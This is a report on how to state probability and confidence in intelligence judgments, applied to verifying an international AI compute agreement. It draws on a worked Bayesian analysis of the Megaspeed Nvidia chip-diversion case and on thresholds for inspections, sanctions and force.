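A pair of coins shows why the probability alone is not enough. One coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. The other may be bent, and nobody has ever examined it. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent for both. If every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the chance after any number of tosses is

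chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of heads rises to only 50.5 percent for the tested coin but to 92 percent for the unexamined one.

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, gives an example from elections. An analyst might put a candidate's chances at 50 percent because a rigorous study shows an even race, or because the analyst has not studied the race at all. A monitor that reports a 50 percent chance that a warehouse holds AI chips should likewise say whether it has months of conflicting evidence or no evidence.

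### What readers understood by "serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 percent, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

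Ten years later a similar misunderstanding preceded the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. American military planners put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought that meant the odds were good.

Kent proposed five standard phrases tied to numbers, from "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent) to "almost certain" (about 93 percent). He wanted to keep "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. But he found that interpreters of aerial photographs called a building a "possible" factory if that was the most likely of the uses they had considered, which Kent would have called "probable". A monitor that receives a report of a "possible data center" from an image analyst should therefore ask what the analyst means by "possible".

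### The American and British scales

American intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as *Analytic Standards* (2015) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, and amended since. The British scale, called the probability yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

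| American terms | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
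| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British scale has gaps between its bands, so it has no term for 7, 22, 37 or even exactly 50 percent. The American bands meet, so a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The same estimate can also sound quite different in the two countries. At 42 percent, an American analyst would write "unlikely" and a British one "realistic possibility", a phrase that breaks Kent's rule about adjectives.

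Both scales work badly for improbable claims with serious consequences. On both, a 30 percent chance is "unlikely", which may reassure a reader who ought to worry that a treaty partner has 100,000 hidden chips. Kent noticed this problem with his own scale and thought such cases needed a few more words. The scales are even cruder below 5 percent. In the earlier example of 1,000 industrial sites, a flag raised the chance that a site was illicit from 0.2 to 3.5 percent, a 17-fold increase. A British analyst would call both figures a "remote chance", and 0.2 percent is below the American scale's range.

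### What "low confidence" means

Directive 203 tells analysts to explain how well supported a judgment is, considering the quantity and quality of their sources and how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence label, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. An analyst could write, "State X probably has undeclared chips at this site. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one informant."

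The directive does not define the labels. In a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, reported that agencies chose different criteria. All put source quality first, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". The paper discussed whether to improve the guidance, rebuild the system, replace it or leave it alone, and called for more research.

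Under British guidance, analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they analyzed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then briefly explain what uncertainty remains and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

Sources disagree about whether a judgment can be almost certain and still deserve low confidence. The National Intelligence University calls it "nonsensical" to say that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then to express low confidence in that judgment. But Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that a doctor who has run no tests can be nearly certain that a patient does not have a very rare disease. Similarly, a monitor who has not looked inside a randomly chosen warehouse can be almost certain that it contains no secret AI chips. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalled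 telling President Bush that Syria's reactor was "of course" part of a weapons program, even though American officials had only "low confidence" in that judgment.

Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that "confidence" mixes up three separate questions:

- How much reliable evidence about this case supports the estimate?
- How far apart could reasonable analysts' estimates be?
- How much could the estimate change with further investigation?

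They tested whether readers care about the differences by giving 223 students at the National War College, mostly military officers, three hypothetical decisions. In one, the students judged a proposed raid to free hostages who had a 60 or 75 percent chance of being in a compound. The descriptions also varied in how much reliable evidence there was, how much analysts disagreed, and how likely further study was to change the estimate.

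All three affected the students' answers. The prospect of new information had its largest effect on whether to wait, twice its effect on any other answer. When further study could change the estimate, support for gathering more information averaged a little over 5 on a 7-point scale, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further study was unlikely to help, support was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed substantially and 4.3 if they mostly agreed. The experiment shows that officials use these details when they have them, but it does not show that their decisions improve as a result.

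### Arguments about using numbers

Putting numbers beside probability words makes readers more likely to understand them as intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American scale on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time when the text gave only the words, and 66 percent when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Making readers click or hover to see the ranges helped little, so a glossary at the back of a report is a poor substitute for giving the ranges in the text.

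The British government expresses likelihood in words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent could look too precise. That is a good objection to a single number but a much weaker one to a range. "Between 40 and 70 percent" makes the imprecision visible, whereas "likely" stands for a range that the reader may not know.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. This is evidence against the concern that numbers make officials reckless. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. Analysts therefore need training before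 they start using numbers.

Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", argued that many readers want only a general impression, so precision would be wasted on them. Kent admitted this was partly true. When a claim might end a treaty, explaining a precise estimate to such readers in person is better than giving them a vague one.

Numbers can also lose their caveats when someone copies them into another document. Kent's office once had to produce tables of guesses about a future nuclear stockpile, and printed a warning in red across each table in case the table became separated from the text. A monitor could print a similar warning across an estimate of hidden chips.

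Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* that in the 1970s the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency asked why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. According to the National Intelligence University, in 1976 the agency tried using percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped the combination.

### How accurate analysts' probabilities are

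An analyst's probabilities are well calibrated if events rated at 75 percent happen about 75 percent of the time. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked this for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had assigned the probabilities in internal drafts between 2005 and 2011.

The analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074. A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.

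The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent, cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warned other agencies not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that expressed probabilities in words.

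However, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence. One plausible reason is that managers and other experts reviewed the Canadian forecasts before publication, while the officials answered survey questions alone.

Neither result shows how well analysts would judge a claim about secret chips. Mandel and Barnes left out judgments that explained past or current events, as well as the fifth of forecasts with numerical probabilities whose outcomes were ambiguous. A claim that State X has hidden chips is about the present, and the monitor may never learn whether it is true. To build a usable record of accuracy, the monitor could have its analysts write down probabilities for what inspectors will find at declared sites, then score those forecasts after each visit.

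### Rewriting a vague finding

Readers learn very little from the finding "We assess with moderate confidence that State X may have a significant undeclared AI capability at the northern site." "May" could mean 5 percent or 60 percent, "significant" could mean 1,000 chips or 100,000, and "State X" could mean a ministry or a private company based there. The single confidence rating covers all three ambiguous terms.

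A better version can use the invented figures for the hall in the previous section, which has cooling for 60 megawatts. The calculation gave a 12 percent chance that the hall is a secret state AI site and a 48 percent chance that it is a private one, so the chance that it contains AI chips is 60 percent. The ranges for existence and state control show how the estimates would change if AI sites were half or twice as common among such halls as the monitor assumed.

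| Claim | Estimate | Confidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hall contains AI chips | 60% (42–77%) | Moderate: power records and network cables point the same way, but nobody has seen the hardware | Delivery records, or a visit |
| Number of chips, if there are any | Room for 24,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | Low: the chip model is unknown, and the racks may be partly empty | A photograph of the racks; meter readings |
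| The hall contains AI chips and the state controls them | 12% (8–15%) | Low: the estimate depends heavily on one loan filing | Proof of which servers the filing describes; the name of whoever pays for electricity |

The low end of the chip range assumes that the computers get about 43 megawatts and use Huawei chips that need 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The high end assumes 84 megawatts and newer Nvidia chips that need 0.84 kilowatts.

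The finding should also show how far the missing evidence could move the estimates. If the loan filing turned out to describe servers somewhere else, the chance of a secret state site would rise from 12 to 45 percent. If the monitor found a ministry paying the electricity bill, the chance would rise from 12 to 87 percent, assuming that half of secret state sites but only 1 percent of other sites would have such a record. The narrow range of 8 to 15 percent reflects doubt only about how common AI sites are. A reader who saw it without the note on the loan filing could easily think the question was nearly settled.

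The finding might read: "The northern hall probably contains AI chips (60 percent). It is very unlikely to be a secret state AI site (12 percent). We have low confidence in the second judgment because it depends on a loan filing we have not verified. If the filing is about another site, we would raise the 12 percent estimate to about 45 percent."

### Disagreeing in public about the origin of COVID-19

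When agencies disagree, they can negotiate a vague sentence that all of them will sign, or they can publish the disagreement. Directive 203 says analysts should tell readers about significant differences. American agencies published their disagreement about the origin of COVID-19.

According to ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, released in August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Other agencies could not decide, and all the agencies thought both explanations were plausible.

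Some agencies later changed their positions on the origin of COVID-19. ProPublica reports that the FBI favored a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and that the Department of Energy, previously undecided, came to the same view in 2023 with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA also said a laboratory origin was more likely, with low confidence, according to CBS News. Fortune (2025) notes that the CIA had no new intelligence, so it changed its view by reassessing what it already had.

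A 2023 ODNI report attributed the disagreement largely to how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. That explanation is much more useful than a count of agencies, because the judgments of agencies that read the same material are not independent evidence.

The published assessments would have been clearer with probabilities. Without them, two agencies that put the chance of a laboratory origin at 45 and 55 percent would appear to disagree, though their estimates are close, and two at 55 and 95 percent would appear to agree. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team gave a 95 percent chance that he was in the suspected compound, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, gave 60 percent. President Obama asked why they differed, which he might not have known to ask if both had said "probably". Morell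 explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas he remembered how circumstantial evidence had misled the agency about Iraq.

Politicians can still choose the answer they prefer when agencies openly disagree. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", although no agency had publicly expressed high confidence in a laboratory origin. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed that Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, had influenced the assessments. Whether or not the documents prove this, agencies that consult the same outside expert should disclose it, because their judgments may share the same error.

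For the hall in State X, one agency might trust the loan filing and put the chance that the hall is a secret state site at 12 percent, while another thinks the filing describes a different building and puts the chance at 45 percent. If the monitor publishes both figures and explains why they differ, readers can see that the agencies disagree about one document, which an investigator could check with the lender.

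## A worked case: Megaspeed and the missing Nvidia chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centers in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that customs records showed Megaspeed importing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 during site checks. That left about 50,000 missing. American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies it, and according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), no charges against the company had been reported as of November 11, 2026.

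### What happened, and when outsiders learned of it

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese video game company. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) reports that 7Road sold it in 2023 to a British Virgin Islands company called Huang Le Ltd., and that the businesswoman Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, took control. That November, Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company, and four days later Nvidia made it an official cloud partner. Thairath Online, which relays these details from Bloomberg, adds that Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of the year. Megaspeed later imported hardware worth about 800 times as much without explaining who paid.

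The US Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments gave this chronology in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, which Reuters reported in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, *US investigates Nvidia partner Megaspeed over China spy suspicions*.

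The case became public more than a year before that statement. On October 9, 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that American officials were looking into Megaspeed's ties to China, and that American workers had found its Nvidia orders still in boxes at a technology park in Malaysia. Four days later, Senator Cotton's office cited the article in asking the Commerce Department to investigate, which the department had been doing since the previous year.

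Bloomberg published the gap of 50,000 chips on December 22, 2025. Little more came out until November 2026. Bloomberg then reported that at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, had reached Megaspeed in Malaysia in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited also told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Both findings appear in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

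The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, on November 23 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, and points out that the rule contains no statement that any diversion took place. Because the wording includes "or becoming", officials could list the companies without agreeing that diversion had occurred.

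| Event | Date | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department starts investigating | 2024 | October 2025, though without the start date |
| Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | June 2025 | November 2026 |
| American and Singaporean officials visit Megaspeed | June 2025 | December 2025, when Megaspeed mentioned inspections |
| At least 17,544 GB300s reach Malaysia | November 2025 | November 2026 |
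| A company describes a restricted server at a Shanghai site in loan papers | Late 2025 | November 27, 2026 |

An outsider who judged the case at the end of 2025 therefore did not know three of these five facts, although all five events had already happened.

### The rack in Shanghai

On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang (Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Shipping these chips to China without an American license has never been legal. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and the lender's filings gave the rack's serial number.

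Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not name the first buyer, citing company policy. Stan notes that it is unclear how the rack reached China. When the second company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025, it described a server with GB200 chips at the same site and listed 32 servers with H200s.

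The serial number is good evidence that the rack exists and weaker evidence that it is in Shanghai, because a borrower could copy the number from a rack somewhere else. The $14 million loan is also oddly large. Even at black-market prices, such a rack would cost no more than about $8 million, so it probably wasn't the only security. Shuoyao may have pledged more hardware than the reports describe, or the lender may have accepted an inflated value.

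The find also provides little evidence about the 50,000 missing chips. If Kezhan's H200 servers held eight chips each and its GB200 server was a full rack, the two companies described 400 restricted chips, less than 1 percent of the number missing. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed sent hardware to the site, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). The possible links to Megaspeed are indirect. Shuoyao calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". A Tokyo company owns most of Kezhan, and the Chinese news outlet Caixin says that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo company.

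Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. If the filings are accurate, somebody did smuggle one.

### The denials and Singapore's inquiry

Megaspeed answered Bloomberg's report on December 23, 2025, and has stood by that statement since. It said the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites several times over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). It also threatened to sue Bloomberg. But the American investigation was still open, so the June visit had not cleared the company, and a company can move servers after an inspection.

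Nvidia says that investigators "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the diversion claims in 2025, but its accounts are hard to reconcile. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. It also said in November 2025 that the government had told it there was no need to cut Megaspeed off, yet it now says it had banned all sales the previous June. Nvidia may have imposed the ban voluntarily, but 17,544 GB300s arrived after it, perhaps through resellers or on earlier orders, and Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia partner in November 2026.

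China's embassy has called the allegations groundless smears, and Beijing has rejected unnamed officials' claim that Alice Huang is a spy. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that American agencies were still trying to work out her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. They said the evidence so far suggested she was probably someone who shared information, not a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations or reach her for comment.

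Singapore's police investigated whether she had made false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence of an offense. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that downplayed her role at Megaspeed. Singapore has barred her from returning, and its investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. According to China Money Network, Singapore's home affairs ministry said it had not investigated her over alleged ties to China, so the outcome neither supports nor weakens the espionage claim.

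### Five explanations for the missing chips

The question for the matrix is what explains most of the 50,000-chip gap at the end of 2025.

- **Commercial diversion:** Someone sold the chips into China for profit, or was storing them in order to do so.
- **Remote service:** The chips were in data centers outside China that Nvidia had not visited, and customers, many of them Chinese, rented them lawfully.
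- **Storage or transit:** The chips were in warehouses or on their way to lawful sites.
- **Counting error:** The chips were never missing, because one of the two totals was wrong or they covered different things.
- **State-directed diversion:** The chips went to China on the orders of a government body.

Counting error deserves more attention because the reports describe Nvidia's count in two ways. Bloomberg's summary, reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, compares the imports with the chips Nvidia saw when it checked Megaspeed's data centers. Stanciuc says the 50,000-chip shortfall was in the number Nvidia told American officials it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. If so, Nvidia's staff may have inspected the data centers using a list that left out 50,000 chips. They could then truthfully report that everything on the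 list was in place while knowing nothing about the rest.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. The import total runs to November 2025, when the GB300s arrived, and Nvidia had reported the results of its checks by the middle of that month. If all 17,544 GB300s arrived after Nvidia finished counting, they would account for 35 percent of the missing chips, and about 32,000 would still need another explanation.

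The dollar totals are even easier to misuse. Bloomberg counted $4.6 billion of imports. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of at least $4.8 billion for purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate. Reuters found $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*. Sellers may never have filled some of those orders, so the $8.7 billion difference between contracts and imports doesn't establish that any hardware is missing.

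Megaspeed's business certainly includes remote service. The Business Times reports that Alice Huang rented advanced chips to China's top firms, which the law largely allowed until the rule of November 2026. But rented chips still need a site with power and cooling. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips would need about 60 megawatts at sites that Nvidia had overlooked. Tom's Hardware, summarizing Bloomberg's investigation, says that Megaspeed imported more hardware than its declared data center capacity seemed to require, which counts against remote service as the explanation for the missing chips.

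### Scoring the evidence

Each score below is the percent chance that an item would have come to light if the explanation were true. The scores and starting chances are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones. An asterisk marks items that share a source with another item or with the gap.

| Evidence | Source | Commercial diversion | Remote service | Storage or transit | Counting error | State-directed diversion |
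|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | | 22 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Orders still in boxes in Malaysia | New York Times | 30 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Too little data center capacity for the imports | Import records* | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Warehouses said to hold the missing hardware | Nvidia | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Two of eight operators deny having Megaspeed hardware | Operators, through Bloomberg | 30 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
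| Alleged shipments of 240,000 banned chips to China | Two unnamed people | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Trade blacklisting | US agencies* | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| No charges; Singapore finds too little evidence on false declarations | Prosecutors and police | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Suspected intelligence ties | US agencies* | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Blackwells at the Shanghai site | Loan filings | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

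The capacity shortfall is not evidence against a counting error, because an inflated import total would produce both the shortfall and the gap. Nvidia's statement about warehouses favors storage by only two to one, because the company had a commercial reason to say the chips were safe regardless of where they were, and it gave no number.

The lack of charges is weak evidence of innocence because the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation before reaching a conclusion. EconoTimes says the department did so at the Justice Department's request. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's lawyer was involved in the halt.

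The Shanghai filings favor commercial diversion only slightly, because restricted chips have been found at other Chinese sites with no known connection to Megaspeed. They do not favor state direction over the innocent explanations, because a secret state program would be unlikely to borrow this way.

The matrix leaves out two facts because they fit every explanation about equally well. A company with $5.7 million in cash needed outside money whether it was renting chips out or smuggling them. The GB300s that arrived after Nvidia's ban make Nvidia's oversight look poor, but they could have gone anywhere.

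Several well-known accounts are also left out because they add no evidence. Epoch AI's entry for Megaspeed rests on Bloomberg's investigation. C4ADS lists Megaspeed as an example of opaque ownership and cites Bloomberg and the New York Times for the company's size. Senator Cotton's letter cites the New York Times. The blacklisting and the suspected intelligence ties may also be based on the same secret files, so both score low on how well they distinguish between the explanations.

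Multiplying down each column, using only the items that were public at the time, gives a ranking for each date.

| Explanation | December 31, 2025 | November 25, 2026 | December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial diversion | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Storage or transit | 54% | 33% | 28% |
| Counting error | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| State-directed diversion | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Remote service | 9% | 8% | 7% |

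At the end of 2025, storage was the best explanation by a wide margin, because there were reports of boxes in Malaysia and Nvidia said it had located the hardware. By late November 2026, commercial diversion was slightly ahead, mainly because of the allegation about 240,000 chips and the doubts about Nvidia's site visits. The Shanghai find widened the lead. State direction became more likely in November, when the suspicions about intelligence ties were added to the matrix, and then slightly less likely after the loan filings.

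The current ranking depends heavily on the two unnamed people who described the 240,000 chips. Outsiders cannot tell what they saw firsthand. Without their allegation, storage would again lead commercial diversion, 39 percent to 33 percent. If Nvidia's statement about the warehouses proved worthless, commercial diversion would rise to 54 percent.

### Findings on the chips, China and the state

The findings below are this report's own reading of the public evidence as of December 5, 2026. No court or government has adopted them. The ranges show how the estimates change when each explanation's starting odds are half or twice those in the matrix. The estimate for the Shanghai site is a separate judgment about the loan filings.

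| Finding | Likelihood | Confidence | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the 50,000 chips were real and were somewhere Nvidia had not counted them | Very likely: 89% (80–94%) | Moderate: Nvidia itself said it had to look in more warehouses, but nobody has published the two counts side by side | The dates and serial numbers behind each count |
| Restricted Blackwell chips were at the Shanghai site | Very likely: about 90% | Moderate: two borrowers described them separately, but no outsider is known to have seen them | A visit; photographs that show the serial numbers |
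| Most of the 50,000 chips went to China | Roughly even chance: 55% (38–71%) | Low: the estimate turns on two unnamed people and an unsupported statement by Nvidia | Serial numbers from Megaspeed's imports that turn up in China, or at lawful sites |
| Most of the 50,000 chips went to China on the state's orders | Very unlikely: 8% (4–16%) | Low: the only evidence that points to the state in particular is secret and unverified | Orders, payments or messages from officials |

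Neither of the two findings about China implies the other. A few hundred restricted chips were very likely in Shanghai, but they could all have come from suppliers other than Megaspeed. Most of Megaspeed's missing chips could also have gone to China without any reaching the Shanghai building.

The estimate for state direction also shouldn't reassure anyone worried that Chinese authorities tolerate smuggling. A Shanghai government agency wholly owns the leasing firm that lent to Kezhan, and according to Raw Story's summary of the Bloomberg report, the filings suggest that some lenders, including state-linked ones, knew restricted American chips were in the country. The loan is therefore evidence that someone at a state-owned company knew about a few dozen servers, but it does not show that a ministry knew about 50,000 chips or ordered them.

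Sales records would be the quickest way to improve these estimates. If Gigabyte named the first buyer of the GB300 rack, investigators might find out whether Megaspeed ever had it. They could also compare the serial numbers of all the chips Megaspeed imported with those that Nvidia's staff recorded, which would show how much of the gap was a counting error. Prosecutors may already be collecting some of these records. On December 1, 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that prosecutors had sent Nvidia subpoenas and were treating it as a witness, and Bloomberg reported that the requests covered Megaspeed.

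## Deciding when the evidence justifies action

A 12 percent chance that a building holds a state's secret AI chips is a good reason to ask what is inside, but not to bomb it. How much evidence a response needs depends on how much harm it would do if the suspicion were wrong, and how much harm could follow from not acting if the suspicion were right.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a state has broken an agreement. If the monitor acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and it then bears the cost of a false accusation. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, and it bears the cost of a missed breach. Acting has the lower expected cost when

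p × cost of a missed breach > (1 − p) × cost of a false accusation

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed breach)

The table applies this to four responses. The costs are invented and have no units, because only their ratios matter.

| Response | Cost if the state is innocent | Threshold if a missed breach costs 25 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 400 |
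|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 1 | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Inspection | 10 | 29% | 9% | 2% |
| Sanctions | 100 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Force | 900 | 97% | 90% | 69% |

The hall in State X had a 12 percent chance of being a secret state site. That is enough to justify a question from the governments in all three columns, but a government that puts a missed breach at 25 would not yet demand an inspection. If the loan filing proved to be about another building and the chance rose to 45 percent, the government in the last column would impose sanctions and the other two would not, even if all three agreed on the evidence.

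The formula assumes that acting against a guilty state prevents all the harm and causes none, which is badly wrong for military force. If a strike on a guilty state would cause harm of 60 through deaths and retaliation, it would prevent only 40 of the 100 on balance, and the threshold would rise from 90 to 96 percent. If the strike would cause harm of more than 100, no probability of guilt would justify it.

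The formula also compares each response only with doing nothing. At a probability of 55 percent, sanctions pass the 50 percent threshold in the middle column, with an expected cost of 45. If the monitor inspects first and imposes sanctions only if it finds chips, the expected cost falls to 21, assuming inspectors would find 70 percent of real breaches. Inspecting first is better as long as they would find more than about a quarter.

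Baker and colleagues suggest a similar order of responses to ambiguous findings. The monitor would ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or staff more intensively, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. This would be economically expensive, and it would stop violations on those chips but not on hidden ones.

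They also propose partial penalties, because a state could otherwise commit many small violations that each stay below the threshold. If ten independent incidents each had a 30 percent chance of being real, none would justify sanctions on its own in the middle column, but the chance that at least one was real would be 97 percent.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials argued for decades about how much risk of cheating to accept in a treaty. During the 1970s talks with the Soviet Union on limiting long-range nuclear weapons (SALT), the official standard was "adequate" verification. Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (SIPRI, 1985) gives the working definition as confidence that the United States would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time to respond effectively.

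Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, defended this standard by arguing that a cheater would face what he called a double bind, because it could hide its cheating only by keeping it too small to matter.

The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* (1986) described the new standard as more stringent, with an emphasis on on-site inspection. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, also wanted treaties that made ambiguous situations less likely. But the stricter meaning did not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) says the United States has considered treaties "effectively verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, which is almost exactly what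 "adequate" meant in the 1970s.

The choice of word reflected a disagreement about which violations matter. One camp cared only about those that could change the military balance. Another treated a treaty as a contract and wanted every breach pursued, partly because tolerating small ones might invite larger ones. A third assumed that the Soviet Union was cheating and wanted proof that it was not. People in this camp liked to say that the United States had "never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". That statement is true by definition, even if the Soviets had hidden nothing, so it is not evidence of cheating.

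SIPRI's book concludes that only the standard of military significance can keep a verification system working, but even that standard can be hard to defend in public. One proposed ban on producing bomb material would have counted as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That is only one percent a year, but it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown thought a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

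AI compute has the same problem. One percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, about 260 times the number needed to complete, within a month, a training run forbidden by the strictest proposal. Brown's double bind depended on both sides already having thousands of warheads, so a few more made little difference. The double bind might hold under an agreement that only slows AI development, but not under a complete halt, where a stock too small to find reliably could still break the limit.

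### Three inspections or seven

Politics set the standard most clearly in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Instruments in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors. Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy.

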